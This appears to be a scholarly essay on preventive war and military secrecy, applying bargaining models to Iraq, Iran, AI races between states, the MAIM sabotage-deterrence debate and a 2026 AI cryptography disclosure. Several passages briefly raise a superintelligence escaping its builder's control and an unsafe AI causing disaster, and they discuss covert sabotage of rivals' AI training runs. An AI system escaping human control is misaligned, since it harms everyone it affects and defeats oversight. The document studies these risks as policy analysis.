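Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States had good reason to distrust a search that found nothing. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret. When Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered a much larger nuclear programme than foreign intelligence agencies had known about. Iraq also denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

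Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. It did much of this secretly and without proper records, so it couldn't later prove that the weapons were gone. The inspectors left in 1998. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, over the State Department's objection, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

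Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said his remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

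The earlier calculation shows how a government could dismiss those months of searching. If it began 90% sure of a programme and thought that inspectors would catch only half of such programmes, a search that found nothing would lower its suspicion only to 82%. If it thought they would catch 80%, its suspicion would fall to 64%. A second, independent search of that quality that also found nothing would lower it to 26%, and a third to 7%, so a government that begins nearly certain needs a long time to change its mind even if it weighs the evidence honestly.

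Saddam could have made the search much easier. In 2004 he told an FBI interrogator that he had kept inspectors out because he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States might do. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and used chemical weapons heavily. He also seems to have assumed that the CIA already knew he had no such weapons, so he would have seen American accusations as a pretext and expected to gain nothing from more openness.

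When Iraq started to cooperate in late 2002, its past made the cooperation look like guilt. Saddam's officials ordered units to remove any traces of old weapons before inspectors arrived. American intelligence intercepted some of these orders, and Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings to the Security Council as evidence of concealment.

Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of September 2001 made the United States less willing to tolerate such doubts, because an Iraqi bomb seemed more dangerous after them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". Their argument fits the model well, since a rise in the expected loss can lower the threshold for attacking even without new evidence about Iraq.

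Washington also underestimated the toll of attacking. The White House budget director suggested the war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but it eventually cost more than $800 billion. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. Under a realistic estimate, justifying an attack would have required stronger suspicion, perhaps stronger than the evidence could support.

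Other scholars doubt that fear of Iraqi weapons was the main motive. Ahsan Butt argued in 2019 that the Bush administration wanted to demonstrate American power after September 2001, and that Iraq was a convenient place to do it. The timing supports him to some extent. The inspections cost little and were reducing suspicion every week, so a government that mainly wanted to know whether Iraq had the weapons had reason to let them finish, even with an army waiting in Kuwait. The Iraq case is convincing evidence that a hidden or imagined programme can make a preventive war look reasonable, but weaker evidence that such uncertainty was enough to cause one.

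### The strikes on Iran

Unlike Iraq, Iran certainly had a nuclear programme. By June 2025 it had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, so the main doubt was about what Iran intended to do with the uranium. Israel attacked that June, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

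The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Murphy (2026) reports in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that in early October, seven months into the war, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity.

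Experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said the attacks had badly damaged key sites, but thought Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% to make up to ten bombs after further processing.

Outsiders also know less about the programme than they did before the bombing. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June that the IAEA had been unable to inspect the sites hit a year earlier. The agency had no information on the enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that in November the agency did not know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at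 Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that President Trump had said no nuclear deal was needed and that Iranian officials rejected sending the uranium abroad.

A preventive attack can therefore create the conditions for another one. Suppose bombing ends inspections and reduces the share of programmes that outsiders would catch from 80% to 50%. After a search that finds nothing, the estimated chance that the rival has a programme is then 33% instead of 17%, which puts it back above the threshold in the example.

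The strikes on Iran also cast doubt on the assumption that an attack stops the programme. If an attack has only an even chance of stopping it, attacking saves 30 on average, and the government should attack only when its suspicion is above 50%. The strikes may still have been worthwhile for the attackers if they delayed the programme long enough. But knowledge and hidden material survive bombing, and even more of an AI programme could survive, since a developer can copy a trained model to another building.

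### Gradual and abrupt gains in AI

Pruet and colleagues describe a simple scenario with two nations. One leads in militarily important AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other will always be behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker nation has little reason to attack, because it would lose by fighting and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leading nation a decisive advantage, waiting could leave the weaker nation worse off than a war would, so an attack becomes more attractive. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI also brings benefits unrelated to defence.

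With the earlier numbers, the weaker nation's decision depends heavily on whether it expects gradual or abrupt gains. If it is sure they will be gradual, it would lose only 10 from a finished programme and 15 from attacking, so it never attacks. If it is sure they will be abrupt, it would lose 510 from a finished programme, so it attacks once it sees a 3% chance that its rival has one under way.

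The scenario doesn't specify how much the weaker nation can see of its rival's progress, and Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that this matters a great deal. Even if gains were abrupt, a leading nation whose every move was visible might accept rough equality to avoid an attack. But it would be giving up more than a country that gives up a bomb, because the same AI could speed up medicine and economic growth. Progress is most dangerous when it is both abrupt and hidden, as a discovery in software could be.

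### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack can keep the peace between AI powers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

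The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that a state that built superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and everyone's security if it lost control. Because of the risk of losing control, a rival might attack even if it trusted the builder's intentions.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in a desert compound. They argue that satellites could easily detect the compound and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. To keep the threat of sabotage from escalating, they want states to announce what they would do at each stage of a confrontation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

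MAIM resembles the first half of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a visible build-up never starts because the other side would attack it. Its critics mostly worry about the second half. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China can't observe each other's progress well enough. They can watch chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

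Arnold also points out that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and that the work is spread across many laboratories. Spying on a rival to check its progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so watching more closely could cause a confrontation. A state might also spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is.

As a result, he writes, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model altogether and do nothing. Fear of missing such a model makes a mistaken attack more likely, especially if each side thinks the other is about to strike.

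Two other critiques concern what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the event that calls for a response is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the basic account of the rivalry but finds the proposed limits on AI development unclear and impossible to monitor. It also doubts some of the threats.

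Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. In their view, states will want to sabotage each other anyway, and MAIM would make this less reckless through warnings, talks and inspections. Their proposed trigger is AI research that runs without people, with a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, leaving enough time to respond.

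They consider AI projects easy to find and damage at present. The data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They also don't think the trigger has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is.

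The reply is partly fair, since the problems Arnold describes would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But it concedes that poor visibility could push states to attack early or by mistake. The proposed trigger is also hard to detect. Even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, METR could not say precisely how much faster the company's models were improving. A foreign intelligence agency would have more trouble distinguishing AI-accelerated research from research that AI does alone.

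Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state which protects its project from sabotage and refuses to be open about it will confirm its hostile intentions. Iraq shows that this inference can be wrong, because Saddam refused inspections largely out of fear of Iran. Similarly, an AI company might lock down its data centres to keep out thieves.

The ease of sabotage may not be an advantage either. In the earlier table, easier attacks led to more attacks on countries that were building nothing. Ruining an innocent company's training run is much less serious than invading Iraq, but the victim might still see it as a serious attack.

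A mild attack is also a weak deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having rivals wreck it. The example supports their objection. When the rival lost 30 from an attack on top of its wasted effort, monitoring that caught 56% of programmes was enough to deter it. If sabotage destroys only the programme itself, the rival risks only the 10 it spent on trying, and monitoring has to catch more than 83%. Sabotage mild enough for governments to use freely may therefore encourage the projects it is meant to prevent.

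Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. They also acknowledge that a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

### Promising not to use a lead

A country that is ahead in AI could try to reassure its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible when a state will not or cannot make a believable promise not to dominate the others. This is the commitment problem again, because the leading country may mean what it says today, but its rivals have to consider what it might do once nobody could stop it.

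In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They distinguish two difficulties. American power may grow so much that today's penalties would no longer matter, and American intentions may change as new people take office or as dominance comes within reach.

Some familiar ways of showing good faith, such as spending money on reassurance, don't work here. An aggressive government would willingly spend as much as a restrained one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready. The money is gone whatever the government does later, so having spent it gives the government no reason to hold back. Patell and Guest prove that in their model no amount spent this way can distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one.

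A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to exceed everything an aggressive state would gain from breaking its word. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought. The United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Even this could fail if AI made the United States so rich that losing the chips no longer mattered, or so strong that it could take them back by force.

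Patell and Guest also consider making the feared attack impossible. Developers might build AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it, or weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and the rival would have to be sure that no systems without these limits existed. Ordinary AI research could also produce dangerous weapons that didn't depend on the restricted AI.

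Patell and Guest think that almost nothing would completely reassure rivals who are certain that the United States will become dominant and wants to crush them. Real rivals are less certain, so they are easier to reassure. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of losing 510 made up most of the expected loss. If a promise that rivals only half believed reduced that chance to 5%, their expected loss would fall from 60 to 35, and they would attack only if their suspicion exceeded 43%. They might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to hold until then.

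Uncertainty helps here by leaving room for modest steps to reassure rivals, such as regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, and more oversight by Congress. Some of these steps could backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon announced new rules for secret AI weapons, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

### How close governments are to such an attack

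Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. In their survey of the debate, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Pruet and colleagues found no consensus among security specialists even about what stability would require once AI is powerful.

The disagreement is partly about whether governments take the possibility of AI dominance seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts do and assume that their Chinese counterparts are just as alert, while several of their critics doubt that states have so much foresight. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. This suggests that a private company's project could alarm a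 foreign government, though it does not show that the government would plan to attack a data centre.

The record of nuclear programmes suggests that governments consider such attacks more readily than they carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when much stronger countries attacked them. In the two-nation scenario, however, the weaker country would be attacking the stronger one, and both might have nuclear weapons.

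An open attack on American or Chinese data centres would therefore cost far more than the 15 in the example. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raised the cost to 300, even a government certain that its rival had a programme would attack only if it saw at least a 58% chance of the outcome that costs 510. Few governments are likely to be that sure about superintelligence without much stronger evidence of what it can do.

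Secret sabotage is much closer to practical. It costs less, the attacker may stay hidden, and there is a precedent in the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military cyber commands already prepare such operations against rivals' technology as part of their ordinary work. The threshold for using them could be low, and a company whose training run failed might not be able to tell whether an enemy or a bug caused it.

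## Why states hide, reveal or exaggerate what their weapons can do

A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project in secret would probably need a clandestine capability, meaning a weapon or technique that loses much of its value once the opponent learns of it. A hacking technique is one example, because an opponent that knows which software flaw it uses can fix the flaw. Most weapons keep more of their value after they are discovered. An army that knows about a new enemy tank, for instance, still has to stop it.

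*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks it with nuclear weapons, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it. They could have announced it without weakening it. A state with a clandestine capability doesn't have that option, because its opponent may not believe a claim without proof and may learn enough from the proof to counter the capability.

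### When it pays to reveal a secret weapon

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to reveal a clandestine capability when it could replace what it gives away and when it doubts that its rival could develop a countermeasure. According to *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), Green and Long think earlier scholars focused too much on crises and wars, the times when secrecy matters most. In a long peacetime rivalry, a display of strength can attract allies and discourage opponents for years, whereas a secret weapon may never be used.

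The earlier dispute over 100 shows why both conditions matter. Suppose A and B both think A has a 0.55 chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A then secretly acquires a capability that raises its chance to 0.80. A now expects 70 from a war, but B doesn't know about the capability and won't concede more than 65, so they fight.

Suppose A proves that it has the capability instead. If B can't counter it, both sides put A's chance at 0.80 and might settle in the middle of the new bargaining range, at 80. If B can counter it and A has no replacement, A's chance returns to 0.55 and they might settle at 55. Let c be the chance that B finds a countermeasure and r the chance that A can then replace what it lost. Revealing the capability gives A an average of 80 − 25 × c × (1 − r), which is better than the 70 it expects from fighting when:

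c × (1 − r) < 0.40

If A cannot replace the capability, it reveals it only if it thinks B has less than a 40% chance of countering it. If A has an even chance of replacing it, that limit rises to 80%. In this example, the two states settle when A reveals the capability and go to war when A hides it.

Green and Long's 2017 article gives one Cold War example of hiding a capability and one of revealing it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted the Soviet air defence forces' radio traffic, to expose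 Soviet lies about the attack. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen and the air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

A revealed capability can also spread to other countries. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised this risk in *Correspondence*, in response to the theory. Green and Long's second condition covers only part of it. If B copied A's weapon, the two weapons might offset each other, leaving A about where it would be if B had found a countermeasure. But the technology could reach countries that had no part in the dispute, and A would then have to defend itself against all of them.

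Even proof that a weapon is possible can help others build it. Researchers who know that someone has solved a problem have more reason to keep working on it, as Flyorov did when he inferred that an atomic bomb was feasible.

### Submarines and stealth aircraft

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them but kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. They did so after they learned of the tracking from a spy ring, and the United States needed years to recover part of its advantage. The secrecy fits the theory because the Soviets had a countermeasure and the Navy had no ready substitute.

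By 1986 the Navy was openly describing plans to hunt Soviet missile submarines early in a war. Spies had already given away much of the secret, so publicity did less harm than it would have in the 1960s. The Navy also wanted money for a much larger fleet, which is a simpler explanation for some of the publicity.

The secrecy of the 1960s may even have made a crisis safer. Soviet leaders who thought their submarines were safe had no reason to launch missiles early for fear of losing them. A capability can't alarm a rival that doesn't know about it, although the rival will be more alarmed if it finds out during a crisis.

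Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, are a clearer example of deliberate disclosure. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) recounts that the American press reported on the research within a year of the first studies. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, confirmed that the United States had a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He didn't reveal that the Air Force was about to get a stealth attack aircraft, the F-117. It entered service in 1983, and the Pentagon kept it secret until November 1988. The Air Force nearly used it against Libya in 1986, but Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, didn't want to reveal it.

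The United States also seems to have misled the Soviets about how stealth worked. Green and Long describe a campaign that fed the Soviets false technical details while letting them learn that the aircraft were real. A 1985 intelligence estimate forecast that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least a decade, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The second of Green and Long's conditions therefore held.

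But strategy wasn't the only reason for Brown's announcement. President Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber and faced criticism for it in an election year, and the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. A foreign government trying to work out why a rival has revealed a weapon should therefore consider that the announcement may have been meant for voters.

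It is hard to say whether the disclosure deterred anyone. Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet Union increased spending on air defence by 8% a year. He counts this as a benefit to the United States because it diverted Soviet money from offensive weapons. The increase shows that Soviet leaders took stealth seriously, but not that they would otherwise have started a war.

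### How secrecy leaves the owner ignorant

Secrecy can also keep a state from learning how good its own weapons are. In the 1860s France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made hardly any difference when France fought Prussia in 1870. Holmes argues that modern weapons may also perform badly or fail if their crews never practise with them under realistic conditions.

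The people who plan wars may know very little about their own side's most secret weapons. Green and Long report that even in classified American wargames, many participants aren't cleared to know about them. The organisers ask players to trust that these weapons, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

A state that hides a weapon to keep its rival ignorant may therefore leave its own generals unsure of what the weapon can do. Its designers know how it performed in the laboratory, but the generals have only a description. This could make them cautious, but the wargame in which teams readily used cyber exploits suggests that a description may be enough to make people confident.

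### Why hackers can't show their weapons

Cyber weapons are an extreme case because proving that one works usually shows the victim what to fix. Green and Long give the example of reported American efforts to use cyber and electronic attacks to disable North Korean missiles before launch. North Korea could largely defeat these attacks if it understood the weaknesses they exploited.

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" (2017) that hacking a rival's nuclear command system is particularly dangerous because the hack must stay secret to work, while nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing what the other can do. The attacker may press harder in a crisis because it expects the rival's missiles to fail, and the rival may refuse to back down because it expects them to work.

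AI could change this by making cyber weapons easier to replace. A state whose AI could find a new way into a network every week could reveal one as a demonstration and soon replace it if the victim fixed the flaw. With a 90% chance that the victim closes the hole and an 80% chance of finding another, c × (1 − r) is 0.18, well below the limit of 0.40. But the victim could also use AI to find and repair its remaining flaws, which would make replacements harder to find. Whether AI makes states more willing to show their cyber weapons depends on whether it helps attackers or victims more.

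### What a state can safely show

Drone swarms are much easier to display. A parade or exercise with a thousand drones proves that a state can build and coordinate them, and a rival that sees it still has to buy interceptors, guns and jammers and train people to use them. Some of what makes a swarm effective, such as how the drones communicate, may be secret, but the display doesn't have to reveal it. More generally, Holmes recommends convincing others of what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details.

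Target-finding software falls in between. If a state published satellite images in which its software had found a rival's hidden missile launchers, the rival would believe that the software worked. But the rival would also learn which launchers it had hidden badly, and could test new camouflage until the software could no longer find them in that kind of image. A submarine detector designed with AI's help would be even harder to show safely, for the same reason that the US Navy hid its submarine tracking in the 1960s.

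States can also demonstrate general AI ability without showing any weapon. For example, publishing a model's proof of a famous mathematical conjecture shows foreign governments that the model can reason at a very high level, and reveals no military secrets. But mathematical ability is weak evidence of military strength, so such a demonstration may impress a rival without helping it estimate who would win a war.

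### Bluffing about bombers and missiles

Weak states have a reason to exaggerate. In the usual account of the Soviet Aviation Day in July 1955, ten of the new Bison bombers flew past and then returned with eight others, so foreign observers counted 28. Nikita Khrushchev later made similar claims about missiles, boasting that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages.

American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated both forces:

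| Soviet weapons | When the US made the estimate | American estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers in mid-1960 | 1956 | About 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles ready to launch in mid-1961 | Early 1960 | 140 to 200 | About 4 |
| Intercontinental missiles ready to launch in late 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 4 |

The bluffs were only one cause of these errors. The analysts knew roughly how much Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the Soviet Union would build that much. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

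American spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956 and found few bombers. President Eisenhower doubted that the country was falling behind, but he couldn't publish his best evidence without revealing the flights. This secrecy helped to protect a Soviet bluff that the photographs had largely exposed to the American government. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

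Once in office, Kennedy let Khrushchev know that the United States was aware of its lead. By then Washington had ordered a large missile force, so Khrushchev's bluff had helped cause the Soviet inferiority it was meant to hide. He may have sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to close the gap. Saddam Hussein's bluff towards Iran also backfired, by helping to bring on an American invasion.

The United States has also exaggerated what its weapons can do. Mahnken describes missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984 in which an interceptor was supposed to hit an incoming warhead. The test directors secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth, the directors abandoned the plan to use explosives but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's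 sensors could find it more easily, and officials announced a success.

According to a 1993 New York Times report that Mahnken cites, the test fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin. Mahnken thinks American technology worried Soviet leaders, though he doesn't separate the effect of this test from that of the whole missile defence programme. The Pentagon gave up the deception partly because exposure would have made its real achievements less believable.

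A state could cheaply stage a similar test of an AI-enabled weapon. It could choose easy targets, repeat the trial until it went well, or have people secretly do some of the work. Foreign observers would have trouble detecting this, and so might the government's own ministers. Mahnken suggests that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities it doesn't have, to undermine its rivals' confidence. The Soviet experience is a strong argument against doing this with AI, because a rival that believes the hint may arm faster, or attack before it expects the weapon to be ready.

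### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

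Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said post-quantum cryptography did not share the weaknesses they had found, and they brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

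The companies said they looked for such weaknesses mainly because finding them early gives defenders time to act, and because stopping the research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Like the American disclosure of stealth, the announcement revealed a capability but not how it worked. Its stated purpose, however, was to get people to replace old encryption, not to deter anyone. There was a good case for withholding the details, since a thief would need them to carry out the attack and a bank could replace its encryption without them.

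Anthropic had been more open about discoveries that endangered nobody. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use. Chinese researchers have been open in similar circumstances. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that Chinese models had helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese encryption standards. China had published the proposals for researchers to test. If laboratories publish harmless discoveries and keep dangerous ones secret, a foreign government that relies on published research will underestimate what AI can do to systems in use.

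Outsiders could not tell how serious the December findings were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses broke the affected cryptography or only undermined some of its mathematical assumptions. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several theories from experts, including an unconfirmed report that someone had broken a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, thought many people had read far too much into the official warnings.

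Allied governments mostly repeated the American advice. The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe cryptography. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Britain kept its own timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

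In China, Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) relayed the American warning. China was already in a dispute with Britain over AI and hacking. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that in November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson rejected a British claim that China would probably use AI for frequent hacking by 2028, and called for new rules under the United Nations.

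Whitehouse also tried to reassure the public by saying that criminals were unlikely to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That is comforting to bank customers but not to a foreign defence ministry, whose messages American intelligence would want to read. The ministry would have to consider that the United States might know how to break encryption the ministry still uses, and no public statement rules this out.

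The ministry might also wonder how long the Americans had known. Soghoian suggests that the NSA may have found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for spying, though he has no evidence that it did. He also says that the US process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Switching to new encryption would not protect any data the Americans had already collected. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that American adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, and the United States could do the same to them.

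The announcement therefore left the American government with hidden strength of uncertain size. That strength may be small, and the US agencies may not know how much AI could increase it. But a rival that assumes the worst cannot easily find out that it is wrong.

### When everyone keeps secrets

Two states can each have good reasons to keep a secret and still both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose A and B have each found a different flaw in software that both use. If a state publishes its flaw, everyone fixes it. If it keeps the flaw secret, it gains 4 from spying and the other state loses 6. Whatever B does, A is better off by 4 if it keeps its secret, and the same is true for B. But if both keep their secrets, each gains 4 and loses 6, a net loss of 2 that they would have avoided if both had published.

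This depends on the flaw hurting the victim more than it helps the spy, which is plausible for encryption that protects hospitals and banks as well as armies. It also assumes that B doesn't know about the flaw A found. If B has also found it with probability q, A's secret is worth only 4 − 6q, because B can use the same flaw against A until someone fixes it. A does better to publish if q is above two thirds. Two American companies found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months, so AI may be making such rediscovery more likely, which would give even a selfish government less reason to keep these secrets.

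Secrecy about weapons can have a worse result. Suppose A and B look evenly matched in the dispute over 100, and each would again lose 10 in a war. Each has a secret weapon that would raise its chance of winning by 0.15, but the other could easily counter it if it knew about it.

| Who has a secret weapon | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Settlements that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
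| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | A gets 40 to 60 |
| Only A | 0.65 | 0.50 | A gets 55 to 60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.35 | None |

If only A has a secret weapon, it does better by keeping the weapon secret. It can then get at least 55 in a settlement, compared with about 50 if it shows the weapon and B counters it. B can reason the same way about its own weapon. But if both keep their weapons secret, their estimates differ by 0.30, and they can't agree on a settlement. If the two weapons cancel out in the war that follows, each side can expect only 40.

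The two states could avoid this war if each believed there was at least a one-in-three chance that the other was hiding a similar weapon, because their estimates would then be close enough for a settlement. In a crisis, however, the same suspicion would give each more reason to strike first.

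## Whether more disclosure would make war less likely

If secrecy can cause wars, states might prevent some of them by telling each other more. In the last example, A and B could have settled if both had shown their secret weapons.

Those weapons already existed. While states are still competing to build a weapon, learning about a rival's progress can also make them more reckless.

### When rivals know how close they are

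*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that harms everyone.

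For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.8 could beat it by cutting its safety to 0.4, but its AI would then have a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

How much risk a team will take depends partly on its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

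Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which nobody knows any team's capability (shared ignorance), each team knows only its own (hidden strength), and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
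| Enmity of 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

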